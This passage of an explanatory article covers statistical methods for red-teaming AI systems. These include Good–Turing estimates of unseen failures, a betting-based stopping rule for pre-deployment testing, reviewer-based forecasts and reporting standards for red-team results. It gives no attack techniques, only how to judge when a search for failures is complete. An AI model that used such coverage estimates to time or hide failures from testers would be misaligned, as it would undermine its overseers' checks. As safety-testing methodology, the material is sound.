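*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors. The recordings were sorted by activity (14 groups), then by activity and sensor angle (44 groups), then by intensity of movement as well (78 groups). With each finer sorting, a larger share of the data fell into groups with too few examples to rely on.

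For the hospital's original panel of three, the Good–Turing estimate ranges from zero to 67%, depending on how the reports are grouped. Grouped by behaviour, eight of the 12 reports are singletons, so the next report has an estimated 67% chance of being new. Grouped by repair, with each problem counted once per reviewer, six of 11 are singletons, which gives 55%. Grouped by topic, none are, so the estimate is zero. The panel should choose the grouping that suits its decision. If engineers want to know whether they will need further repairs, a report should count as new only if the repairs they already plan wouldn't fix it.

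### When to stop

If a team recalculates its estimate after every test and stops as soon as the number looks low enough, it will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that stays valid however often the team checks its estimate.

The rule works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next test is below 10%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 10% after each test that reveals nothing new and shrinks by 90% after each test that reveals a new kind of failure. If the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler makes no money on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A team that stops testing when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of stopping while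 the chance is still 10% or more.

Reaching $20 takes 32 tests if none reveals a new failure, and each new failure adds about 25 more tests. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points so that a run of early failures doesn't delay the result too long.

Li and colleagues tried the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding assistants, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new failure was below 10%. In another version, a cheaper, less reliable AI judge labelled most sessions. This cut the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

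The rule requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, and red-teaming sessions rarely do either. It also ignores severity, so a rare failure that testing misses could involve a fatal dose.

A red-team organiser can use a rougher rule based on reviewers. After k reviewers, the next one from the same pool should find about

Q₁ / k

new problems. If ten reviewers have eight singletons between them, the eleventh should add about 0.8, and the organiser can decide whether that is worth the cost.

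This forecast applies only to the same pool. In the chatbot with 50 medical and 50 security problems, ten pharmacists would have about ten singletons, so an eleventh should add about one problem. A security tester would add about 16. Before ending the search, the organiser should therefore try someone different:

1. Before testing starts, write down the matching rule and the smallest number of new problems that would justify another reviewer.
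2. Have at least four reviewers of each kind work alone, since estimates from fewer are unreliable.
3. After each batch of reviewers, calculate Q₁/k for each kind, both for all problems and for severe ones.
4. If the result is too low for two batches in a row, stop hiring that kind and try people with different knowledge or methods.
5. End the search when several new kinds of reviewer have also added little.

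Another check is to plant problems and count how many the panel finds. If it finds 15 of 20, it may have found about 75% of the real ones too. But planted software faults can be much easier to find than natural ones, according to work that Briand and colleagues cite, so the true share is probably lower.

### What a red-teaming report should publish

People outside a company can make these estimates only if it publishes the necessary counts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, and 66 gave the share of attacks that succeeded. At most 12 gave any measure of how varied the attacks were, and most of those measured how similar the wording was, which doesn't show how many distinct problems the attacks exposed.

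A useful report would include:

- a table of which reviewers found each problem, with its severity
- how often each reviewer reported it, including duplicates that the company would normally discard
- everyone who took part, including those who found nothing, with their hours, expertise and tools
- the rule for matching reports, who applied it and how often a second person agreed
- how many reports the company rejected, and why
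- what instructions the reviewers received and whether they could see one another's findings

Reviewers who found nothing matter because they lower the forecast of how many new problems the next reviewer will find. If ten reviewers found eight problems that only one of them noticed each time, this suggests that the next reviewer will add 0.8 new problems (8 ÷ 10). If another 30 people also searched and found nothing, the forecast falls to 0.2 (8 ÷ 40).

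A company can publish most of this without telling attackers how to exploit its system. An entry could read "Problem 17, severe, found by reviewers 3 and 8". If that reveals too much, the company can instead publish the number of reviewers and how many problems were found by exactly one reviewer, by exactly two, and so on. It should give these counts under a narrow and a broad matching rule, so that readers can check whether the search looks nearly complete under both.
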